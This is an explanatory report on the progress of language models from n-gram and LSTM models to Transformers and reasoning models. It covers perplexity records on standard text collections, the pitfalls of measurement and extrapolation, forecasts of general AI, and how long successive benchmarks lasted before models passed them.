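# Progress in Language Models since the Mid-2010s: The Record, Its Base Rates and What Can Be Extrapolated

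## What a language model does and how its progress is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. For decades engineers used them as components of other software. A speech recogniser, for example, needs one to rate "recognise speech" as more likely than "wreck a nice beach", which sounds almost the same. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude perform the same calculation, but they use much bigger neural networks and are trained on much more text.

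In 2012 the best language models were recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time and keep a running summary. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, they struggled to form coherent sentences. Researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind most later models, in 2017. Between 2018 and 2020 developers moved to large models that they first trained on general text and then adapted to particular tasks. Chat assistants reached the public in 2022. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, followed in 2024.

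Forecasters want to know whether this progress will continue and whether it will lead to AI systems that can do most intellectual work. Their arguments rely on a few quantities, most of which are based on the probability a model assigns to the next piece of text.

### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Software can split a rare word into smaller parts, down to single letters if necessary, so a fixed vocabulary of tokens covers any text.

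The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The network gives raw scores of 1.2 to "all", 0.9 to "the", 0.1 to "your" and −0.5 to "that". A formula called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text.

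Operators usually divide the scores by a number below one, called the temperature, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises to 0.59. Because tokens are still drawn at random, two runs of one model on the same question can end differently, which matters for the test scores discussed later.

Many tasks, including exam questions, can be posed as text prediction. If a text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and then signals that an answer comes next, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

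A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network that determine how it converts text into scores. Training software sets them by checking, at each position in a training text, what probability the network gave to the token that came next, and then adjusting the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

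Pretraining is the first and most general stage, in which developers apply this procedure to very large collections of text. Jurafsky and Martin describe two collections that anyone can inspect. C4 holds 156 billion tokens of filtered English web text, and Dolma holds three trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedias and social media. Developers also remove duplicates and score documents for quality, so they can improve a model with better data as well as with more of it.

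Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Developers may train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They may also train it on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and adjust the parameters to make responses like the preferred one more likely. For reasoning models, they also use reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards outputs that reach a correct answer.

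The parameters normally stay fixed once a trained model is in use, but the output depends heavily on the prompt, the text that a user supplies. A few solved examples in the prompt often improve the answers to the next problem, and Jurafsky and Martin stress that this happens without any change to the parameters.

Improvements can come at any of these stages, and a given measurement may capture only some of them. For example, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate how fast pretraining methods improved. They deliberately leave out better fine-tuning, better prompting and added search procedures, although these can greatly raise a finished model's performance on tasks such as programming.

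### Loss and perplexity

The most direct measure of a language model is how well it predicts text that it did not meet in training. For a text of *n* tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually occurred:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

The term p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The loss is called cross-entropy, and lower is better. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. In the four-word example, the next word contributes about 1.2 bits to the loss if it is "all" and about 3.6 bits if it is "that".

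Perplexity is the same information on another scale:

perplexity = 2^loss, with the loss in bits (or *e*^loss, with natural logarithms)

Perplexity gives the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, use a toy language made up of the words red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". This is equivalent to a choice among fewer than two equally likely words, although all three remain possible at every step.

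Suppose two models have perplexities of 100 and 20 on the same ordinary text. Their losses are log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits and log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits per token, a difference of 2.3 bits. The first model gave the true next token a geometric average probability of 1 percent, and the second gave it 5 percent. A further fall in perplexity from 20 to 4 would reduce the loss by another 2.3 bits, even though it is a drop of 16 points rather than 80. Readers who compare perplexities by subtraction will therefore tend to underrate later progress.

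Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the overall frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. The model that took the previous word into account had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109. The first word of context reduced the average uncertainty by 2.5 bits per word, and the second reduced it by about 0.6.

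Two such numbers are comparable only if the test text was absent from the training data and the models divide text in the same way. If the test text was in the training data, the result will look better than it should. This fault, called contamination, affects every other public test as well. The division of text changes the number even when the predictions are the same. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-word passage is 6,000 bits, it averages 6 bits per word, a perplexity of 64. If the software splits the passage into 1,500 tokens, the same predictions average 4 bits per token, a perplexity of 16. Jurafsky and Martin accept comparisons only between models with identical vocabularies.

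Even an ideal model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers call this the irreducible loss. A loss curve has to flatten as it approaches this limit, and the flattening is little evidence that the model has stopped becoming more useful. According to Jurafsky and Martin, lower perplexity usually goes with better results on tasks such as translation but does not guarantee them, and they recommend confirming any improvement in perplexity by measuring performance on the task itself.

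### Training compute and logarithmic axes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For pretraining there is a widely used approximation:

C = 6ND

C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Computing the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. So does a model with two billion parameters and 10 billion tokens. The formula does not measure how effectively the developer used that compute.

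*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that two influential studies of how loss depends on scale, known as Kaplan and Chinchilla, counted N differently. Chinchilla included all parameters, while Kaplan excluded the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into lists of numbers for the network to process. Figures for C from different publications can differ for this reason alone. The formula also leaves out the post-training of reasoning models, during which the model generates large amounts of text.

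Researchers nearly always plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. They do this because compute varies too widely between models to show clearly on an ordinary axis. The 231 models that Ho and colleagues analysed span a factor of more than 100 million. On an ordinary axis one metre long, with the largest model at the far end, the smallest would be less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre from zero.

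A second reason lies in the shape of the relationship. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the Kaplan study, describes loss as a power of training compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

C₀ and α are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. The logarithm of L falls in a straight line as the logarithm of C rises, which makes departures from the trend easy to see. But each equal step along the C axis costs ten times as much as the last, so the gains get more expensive even while the line looks steady. Whether the line continues depends partly on whether anyone can pay for the next step.

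### Extrapolation, base rates and reference classes

Extrapolating means extending a pattern beyond the data that established it. If a quantity has doubled every year, extrapolating over five more years gives 32-fold growth. If the doubling stops after two years, the growth is only fourfold. The past data fit both futures equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as knowledge of what drove the growth.

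One outside source of evidence is how other trends have fared. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. In an invented example, 10 of 50 long-running computing trends broke within five years. The base rate is 20 percent, a reasonable starting estimate for a new computing trend before anyone looks at its particulars. If the class were instead 200 trends from all of technology, of which 80 broke, the estimate would be 40 percent. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer examples. No rule settles which class to use, so a base rate means little unless its author says what the class includes.

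Another limit of extrapolation is that extending a loss curve predicts only future loss. Forecasting what a system could do in an office or a laboratory also requires a definition of the ability being forecast and an argument that connects it to loss.

### What counts as a general system

A general system is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including work nobody trained or tested it on. Many writers call this "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and add their own conditions, which make a large difference to when a system would qualify.

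Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), uses tests that a typical college-educated person could pass. They include a conversation in which judges must mistake the system for a human and a score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. A single system must pass them all; a collection of specialised programs does not count. The harder question omits the word "weakly" and uses more difficult tests, including robotic assembly. At the end of October 2025, the forecasters' estimates were October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder. By late July 2026, according to Metaculus's own list of questions, the easier question's estimate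 had moved later, to August 2028, and the harder question's had moved earlier, to October 2032, narrowing the gap from more than five and a half years to about four.

The wording of a milestone can affect forecasts even when the definitions are about equally strict. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can unaided do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that answers from December 2024 gave a 50 percent chance of reaching the first milestone by 2042 and the second by 2098. The gap is odd because machines that can do every task can presumably do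 every occupation too. AI Impacts does not know why it is so wide, but thinks the definitions and the way the questions are asked may each contribute.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, finds that the date for tasks, 2047, circulated far more widely than the later date for occupations. When the reanalysis pooled the answers to both questions and changed some of the statistical methods, the median was 2073.

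## Prediction error on fixed texts, from recurrent networks to Transformers

For about ten years, researchers trained and tested language models on the same few collections of text, each with a fixed split between training and test words. The published perplexities therefore form the longest like-for-like record of progress in the field, from programs that count word sequences, through recurrent networks, to the Transformer.

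Three collections of text supply most of the record. Penn Treebank consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles. According to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of results, it has 929,000 training words and 82,000 test words. Its text is all lower case and has no punctuation. N stands for every number, and a single "unknown" symbol replaces all but the 10,000 most frequent words. The One Billion Word Benchmark holds about 829 million words of news text with a vocabulary of 793,471. Its sentences are in random order, so nothing before the current sentence helps to predict the next word. WikiText-103 holds 103 million words of whole Wikipedia articles, so earlier paragraphs can help to predict later ones. Perplexities on different collections are not comparable, so only a fall in perplexity on the same collection counts as progress.

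### Counting word sequences

An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from counts in its training text. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words. If "and thanks for all" occurs 50 times and "the" follows it 40 times, the estimated probability of "the" is 40/50, or 0.8.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, but Penn Treebank has fewer than a million words, so most sequences never occur in it. Plain counting would give most sensible continuations a probability of zero, and a single such word in the test text would make the loss infinite. The standard remedy, Kneser-Ney smoothing, subtracts a little from every count and gives the freed probability to estimates based on shorter contexts.

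*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) lists Penn Treebank results from 2012 onwards. The first is a perplexity of 141.2, from a smoothed 5-gram model by Tomas Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig. Jurafsky and Martin's three-word model had a better perplexity, 109, on *Wall Street Journal* text, but it was trained on about 40 times as much text.

N-gram models were hard to displace. In *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2023) recall a long-standing belief that neural networks beat n-gram models only on small datasets and would lose their advantage as the data grew.

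### Recurrent networks and the LSTM cell

A recurrent network replaces the counts with a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word it computes

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

Here x_t is a list of numbers that represents the current word, and h_{t−1} is the summary after the previous word. W, U and b are parameters, and tanh maps each result to between −1 and 1. A softmax then converts h_t into probabilities for the next word. Words with similar uses acquire similar numbers during training, so examples of "on Monday" also improve the predictions after "on Tuesday", whereas an n-gram model counts the two phrases separately.

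Mikolov and Zweig's recurrent network had a perplexity of 124.7 in 2012, a fall from 7.14 to 6.96 bits per word. The network rewrites its whole summary of the preceding text at every step, so the influence of an early word tends to fade within a few steps.

Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997, adds a separate store called the cell state. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, used a version that reduces to these equations for a single layer, leaving out constant terms:

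i = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1})  
f = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1})  
o = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1})  
g = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1})  
c_t = f ⊙ c_{t−1} + i ⊙ g  
h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The lists i, f and o are gates. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state c_{t−1} is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the updated cell state reaches the hidden state. An entry in the cell state keeps 90 percent of its value after ten words if its forget gate stays at 0.99, but only 35 percent if the gate stays at 0.9. Training sets the parameters that control the gates, so the network can hold some information for a long time and drop the rest.

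The LSTM's benefit was clearest with plenty of data. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) found that an ordinary recurrent network of comparable size had a perplexity about 5 points higher than an LSTM's on the One Billion Word Benchmark. On the smaller Penn Treebank, the LSTM alone achieved little, and the best one that Zaremba and colleagues could train without regularization had a perplexity of 114.5.

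### Dropout and the fall to 57

The obstacle on Penn Treebank was overfitting. A large network memorises chance patterns in a small training text and so predicts new text worse. Without a way to counter this, Zaremba and colleagues had to limit their network to 200 units per layer.

Dropout, one such countermeasure, randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training, so that no prediction can rely on any one value. It had worked well in other networks but badly in recurrent ones, because the noise accumulates from word to word. If half the values were dropped at each step, a value stored in one place would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten steps.

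Zaremba and colleagues applied dropout only to the connections that run upwards, from the input through the layers to the output, and not to the connections between successive words. Information in a network of L layers then passes through dropout L + 1 times, however many words it has to cross. This let them train a network with 1,500 units per layer, which reduced perplexity to 78.4. That single network did better than an ensemble of ten separately trained networks without dropout, which reached 80.0 when their predictions were averaged.

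Others found ways to protect the connections between words from overfitting too. In *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani drop the same units at every word of a sequence, so the remaining units can carry information without interruption. Their large model reached a perplexity of 75.2, or 73.4 when they averaged the predictions of many random versions of it. Another improvement, weight tying, uses one table of word representations for both input and output, which leaves fewer parameters to overfit.

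The AWD-LSTM of Merity and colleagues combined several of these measures and reached a perplexity of 57.3 in 2017. It zeroes some of the parameters on the connections between words, whereas earlier methods zeroed the values passing through those connections. It also averages the parameters over the later steps of training. Perplexity rose to 68.9 when Merity and colleagues stopped zeroing parameters, and to 63.7 when they replaced the averaging with ordinary training.

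The three years from 78.4 to 57.3 give a yearly rate:

log₂ 78.4 = 6.29 bits per word  
log₂ 57.3 = 5.84 bits per word  
(6.29 − 5.84) / 3 = 0.15 bits per word per year

Perplexity fell by about 10 percent a year at that rate. The geometric mean probability of the correct word rose from 1.3 percent to 1.7 percent over the whole period.

### How much of the fall was tuning

That calculation starts and ends with LSTMs, but newer designs held the record in between. The recurrent highway network, which updates its state several times per word, reached 65.4 in 2016. A cell that an automated search designed for this collection reached 62.4.

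Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, asked whether these records were due to the designs themselves. Results also depend on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the proportion of values to drop. Developers usually tune their own new design more carefully than the old one they compare it with. Melis and colleagues tuned all three designs with the same automatic program, at 24 million parameters each. The LSTM scored 58.3, the machine-designed cell 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. All three beat their previously published results, and the LSTM, the oldest design, improved most. An LSTM with only 10 million parameters reached 59.6.

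They also retrained the best models from different random starting points to see how much chance alone could change a result. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 perplexity point was reliable on collections of this size. The LSTM's lead over the highway network clearly meets that standard, while its lead over the machine-designed cell barely meets it.

Their LSTM was not quite standard, since it capped the input gate, but the cap cannot explain the result. Without it, the 24-million-parameter version's perplexity rose to 61.3, while the small version's improved slightly, to 58.9. Merity and colleagues got 57.3 with the ordinary equations.

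The models did get better at predicting unseen text, but Melis and colleagues undermined the view that better designs were the reason. The whole fall of 0.45 bits came from better regularisation, training and tuning of models that used a cell from 1997. A forecaster who had counted each new record as evidence of a steady supply of better designs would have been wrong about the cause, and gains from tuning run out once the settings are near their best.

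### Attention and the Transformer

On the larger collections, a new design did make a large difference. An LSTM still has to carry information through every word between where it occurs and where it matters. Training also has to go one word at a time, because computing the state at word 500 requires the state at word 499. This wastes much of the capacity of graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once.

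Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation systems. *Building a Multi-domain Neural Machine Translation Model using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) describes it as a weighted average of the hidden states for all the words in a sentence, with weights that the network learns to compute. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. They called the result the Transformer. Its central formula is

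Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the network multiplies the token's current representation by three matrices of parameters to get three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The tables Q, K and V hold these lists for every token in the passage. To score how much one token should contribute to another, the network multiplies the receiving token's query by the contributing token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Long lists tend to produce large scores, which would make softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, so the formula divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of a key. If three tokens then have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the average of their values, weighted accordingly.

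A Transformer layer computes this weighted average several times in parallel, with different matrices, and then processes each token's result separately through a small ordinary network. A weighted average ignores order, so the input must also include a signal for each token's position. Language models also need a mask that gives later tokens a weight of zero, so that the network can't copy the token it is supposed to predict.

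A Transformer trains faster than a recurrent network because the whole training passage is known in advance, so the software can compute all the queries, keys and values at once and score every pair of tokens in a single matrix multiplication. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent layer needs 1,000 steps in sequence, while a Transformer layer needs a few large operations. A Transformer still generates text one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger translation model in 3.5 days on eight GPUs, using what they estimated was a small fraction of the computation behind the best earlier systems. Later studies of the sources of progress have estimated how much computing power the design saves in language modelling.

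The number of token pairs grows with the square of the length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many scores. Developers therefore cut long texts into segments, and a basic Transformer cannot use anything before the current segment. Transformer-XL, published in 2019, stores the internal results from earlier segments and lets later tokens attend to them. *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) explains that training does not propagate gradients through these stored results, which limits the extra computation.

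Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 18.3 on WikiText-103, down from 36.4 for a 2018 LSTM, an improvement of almost one bit per word. On Penn Treebank it scored 54.5, worse than the 52.4 already reached by the best LSTM variant. Attention helped on WikiText-103, which has long articles and a hundred times as much training text.

Comparing published records does not isolate the effect of attention, because the later models were often larger and trained with newer methods. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (Sun and Iyyer, 2021) made a closer comparison, starting from a 2003 neural design that joins the representations of the last few words and feeds them through a network. The original design had a perplexity of 216 on the WikiText-103 validation text, a portion set aside for checking models during development. Perplexity fell to 31.7 when Sun and Iyyer made the network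 deeper and wider, lengthened its window, added a rough summary of the earlier text and trained it with current methods. A Transformer, also with 148 million parameters, reached 25.0.

The fall in perplexity from 216 to 25.0 equals 3.1 bits, and the modernised old design achieved 2.8 of them. Some of those 2.8 bits came from changes to the design itself, so the split is rough. It still suggests that attention accounted for a minor part of the total fall, and that most of the fall came from size and from training methods that any network could use.

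### The record by date

The table gives test perplexities for single models trained only on the collection's own training text. It leaves out ensembles and two methods that use the test text during evaluation. A cache raises the probability of words that have occurred recently, and dynamic evaluation keeps adjusting the model's parameters. Both lower perplexity noticeably. For example, a cache took AWD-LSTM from 57.3 to 52.8. The newest WikiText-103 entry, *GNN-LM* (2021), looks up similar passages in the training text while it predicts.

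| Year | Model | Penn Treebank | One Billion Word | WikiText-103 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Smoothed 5-gram (Mikolov and Zweig) | 141.2 | – | – | Merity and colleagues |
| 2012 | Recurrent network (Mikolov and Zweig) | 124.7 | – | – | Merity and colleagues |
| 2013 | Recurrent network with n-gram features | – | 51.3 | – | Jozefowicz and colleagues |
| 2014 | Large LSTM with dropout | 78.4 | – | – | Zaremba and colleagues |
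| 2016 | Large LSTM with spelling-based input | – | 30.0 | – | Jozefowicz and colleagues |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | – | – | Merity and colleagues |
| 2018 | AWD-LSTM-DOC | 52.4 | – | – | NLP-progress |
| 2018 | Transformer with adaptive embeddings | – | 23.7 | 20.5 | NLP-progress |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL | 54.5 | 21.8 | 18.3 | NLP-progress |
| 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 50.1 | – | – | NLP-progress |
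| 2021 | GNN-LM | – | – | 14.8 | *GNN-LM* |
| 2022 | Mogrifier RLSTM | 47.9 | – | – | NLP-progress |

The largest single drop in perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark, from 51.3 to 30.0, was due in large part to larger models. Jozefowicz and colleagues widened a one-layer LSTM from 512 units to 2,048 and saw perplexity fall from 54.1 to 43.7. With 8,192 units, wider internal connections and dropout, it fell to 32.2. Their best model took three weeks to train on 32 GPUs, whereas Zaremba and colleagues had trained theirs in a day on one. Later experiments produced formulas for how prediction error depends on model size.

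Models trained on outside data belong in a separate table. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) mainly on web text and tested them on Penn Treebank without using its training set. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a perplexity of 20.5, which is 15 points below the previous record. GPT-2 held that record, so its perplexity must have been about 35.5. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) cites a Transformer with eight billion parameters, trained on 170 gigabytes of text, that reached a perplexity of 10.7 on WikiText-103.

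| Year | Model trained on outside data | Penn Treebank | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | about 35.5 | – |
| 2019 | Eight-billion-parameter Transformer | – | 10.7 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | – |

The two tables allow a small test of extrapolation. Extending the 2014–2017 rate on Penn Treebank by three years gives a predicted perplexity of about 42 for 2020. The best single model under the old rules was then at 50.1, worse than predicted, while GPT-3 was at 20.5, far better. Between 2017 and 2022 the series under the old rules fell by only 0.05 bits a year, a third of the earlier rate. Jozefowicz and colleagues had already described overfitting as the main characteristic of the Penn Treebank task, and a network can learn only so much from a million words. Developers got past this limit by training on more text, which the old rules did not allow.

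### Why the series stops

The newest entries on NLP-progress date from 2022, and nobody can extend the series properly to current models. One reason is the division of text into tokens. The old results are per word, while newer models predict parts of words. *Megatron-LM* (2019) shows how to convert:

perplexity = exp(total loss over all the model's tokens / number of words in the original text)

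The total loss here uses natural logarithms. The conversion removes most of the problem, but evaluators still have to decide how much earlier text the model gets for each prediction. A Transformer accepts a fixed number of tokens, 1,024 in this case, and running it afresh for every token of the test would take a great deal of computation. Sun and Iyyer scored only the last 128 tokens in each block of 512, so that every scored token had at least 384 before it. Scoring all 512 would give the same model a worse result. Penn Treebank is also harder for a model trained on ordinary text because it lacks punctuation and contains "unknown" symbols.

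Contamination is harder to repair, because the test part of WikiText-103 comes from Wikipedia, which nearly every large training collection includes. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* questioned the 10.7 result for this reason in 2019. A year later GPT-3's developers left out WikiText-103 and the other Wikipedia tests because the model's training data contained all of their text, and the One Billion Word Benchmark because the data contained much of it. They kept Penn Treebank because it predates the modern internet.

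Most developers of commercial models now publish neither their training data nor their models' perplexity on these collections, and outsiders usually cannot obtain the probability that such a model gives to a word of their choice. Post-training also changes the probabilities, so a chat assistant's perplexity on newspaper text would not measure quite the same thing as the old series.

Even the older results need some caution, because Herel and Mikolov tried to retrain the leading models and report that published code often did not work as claimed. Where they succeeded, their results were close to the published ones. Their Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 55.4 on Penn Treebank, against the published 54.5. By averaging different kinds of model, they reached 47.3 on Penn Treebank and 13.3 on WikiText-103.

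### From lower perplexity to ability

Samples of generated text give a first impression of what the falls in perplexity meant. Zaremba and colleagues had their 2014 model continue "the meaning of life is", and it produced "that only if an end would be of the whole supplier". Two years later, an ensemble by Jozefowicz and colleagues, with a perplexity of about 26 on a different text collection, produced "About 800 people gathered at Hever Castle on Long Beach from noon to 2pm". This sentence is grammatical but factually wrong, because Hever Castle is inland, in Kent.

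Tang and Lin (2018), in *Progress and Tradeoffs in Neural Language Models*, compared a 5-gram model with a recurrent neural model on perplexity and on a practical task, suggesting three words on a phone keyboard. From the 5-gram model to the neural one, perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 141.5 to 56.8, but the share of cases in which the right word was among the three suggestions rose only from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 152.7 to 32.8 and the share rose from 39.8 to 53.5 percent.

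Tang and Lin use the three-word text "choo choo train" to explain how perplexity can fall without the model's top guess being right more often. A model that always gives "choo" a probability of 0.1 and "train" 0.9 guesses one word in three correctly and has a perplexity of 4.8. Moving both probabilities towards one half lowers the perplexity to almost 2, but the top guess is still "train" every time. Loss in bits tracks the share of correct guesses much better than perplexity does. Across individual sentences, Tang and Lin found a nearly linear relation between loss and the share of wrong guesses, with correlations of about 0.9 for the neural models.

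An average also doesn't show which words a model has become better at predicting. The model in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* improved on Transformer-XL by 2.6 percent for frequent words and by about 20 percent for infrequent ones. Infrequent words include most names and technical terms, which often matter more to a reader than "of" or "the".

Sun and Iyyer found the largest difference in ability between models with similar perplexity. On LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels, their modernised version of a 2003 network had a perplexity of 44.5 and the Transformer 41.8, a difference of 0.09 bits per word. They then tested both models on passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. The Transformer got 30.6 percent right and the older design 0.4 percent. On passages without that requirement, the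 Transformer got 35.8 percent right and the older design 30.5 percent. Words that depend on distant context are rare enough to have little effect on the average loss, so the loss barely shows whether a model can use such context.

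## Test scores, and how long each test lasted

Two models with almost the same loss can differ widely in what they can do, as the LAMBADA passages showed, so researchers also test abilities directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. When the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated.

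### From one model per task to one model for many

Until about 2018, developers usually built a separate network for each task and trained it on examples that people had labelled. A program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative learned most of its English from the labelled reviews. Many developers started with ready-made lists of numbers representing individual words, but the rest of the network began from random values.

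Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, instead started from a complete language model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Word Representation Models* (2020) describes the three steps of their method, ULMFiT. The developer first pretrains an LSTM to predict the next word of WikiText-103, then continues this training on text from the task at hand, such as unlabelled film reviews. Finally, the model learns from labelled examples to output a category. Further training of a pretrained model is called fine-tuning.

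Fine-tuning can erase what the model learned earlier. To limit this, Howard and Ruder gave each layer its own learning rate, raised the rates briefly before lowering them slowly, and trained the top layer alone before unfreezing the lower ones. A three-layer LSTM trained this way beat specially designed systems on six text-classification tasks, with the same settings on every task apart from dropout. What the network had learned by predicting Wikipedia text evidently helped with quite different tasks.

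OpenAI applied the same idea to a Transformer in June 2018. Radford and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained the first GPT model on about 7,000 unpublished books. They rewrote each task as a single sequence of text, so the network needed few new parts. The model set records on 9 of 12 tasks. In October, Devlin and colleagues (2018) at Google followed with *BERT*. They hid 15 percent of the tokens and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. BERT is therefore not strictly a language model, but using the words on both sides helps when the whole text is available. On GLUE, an average over nine language tasks, GPT scored 72.8 and BERT 80.5.

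Fine-tuning still needed labelled examples, often thousands, and a separately adjusted copy of the model for each task. GPT-3 replaced both with a few solved examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0 and the best fine-tuned system 89.0. Prompting scored 17 points below the best system, but it let researchers test an existing model on a new subject without first collecting a training set.

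### Nine tests and their lifetimes

All nine tests in the table were hard for the models of their time. In SQuAD, the model finds the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question, and its score measures overlap with the expected words. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, so guessing gives 25 percent. MATH has school competition problems, Humanity's Last Exam has specialist questions from many fields, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has research-level mathematics problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions.

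A test counts as passed here when a model first beats the human baseline, or reaches 90 percent if no individual human score exists. The time a test lasted is the number of months from the month it launched to the month a model passed it.

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch (%) | Human baseline (%) | Passed | Months | Latest score found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 91.2 | October 2018 | 28 | about 95 (2021) |
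| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 | about 91 (2022) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 | about 91 (2022) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9 | 89.8 | December 2023 | 39 | 92.3 (2024) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9 | 90 | September 2024 | 42 | about 98 (2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10 | none | – | – | 44.4 (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5 | at least two people solved each task | July 2026 | 16 | 95.8 (November 2026) |
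| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5 | none | September 2026 | 14 | 97.6 (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5 | people solved every game | September 2026 | 6 | 100 or 70.3, depending on the software around the model (November 2026) |

The recent ARC-AGI scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs those tests. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath and that Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

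Models passed eight of the nine tests, after 6 to 42 months, with a median of 18. The recorded score on the ninth, Humanity's Last Exam, predates most of the 2026 model releases, so models may have passed it since. If these nine are the reference class, a new test of this kind has roughly an even chance of lasting more than a year and a half.

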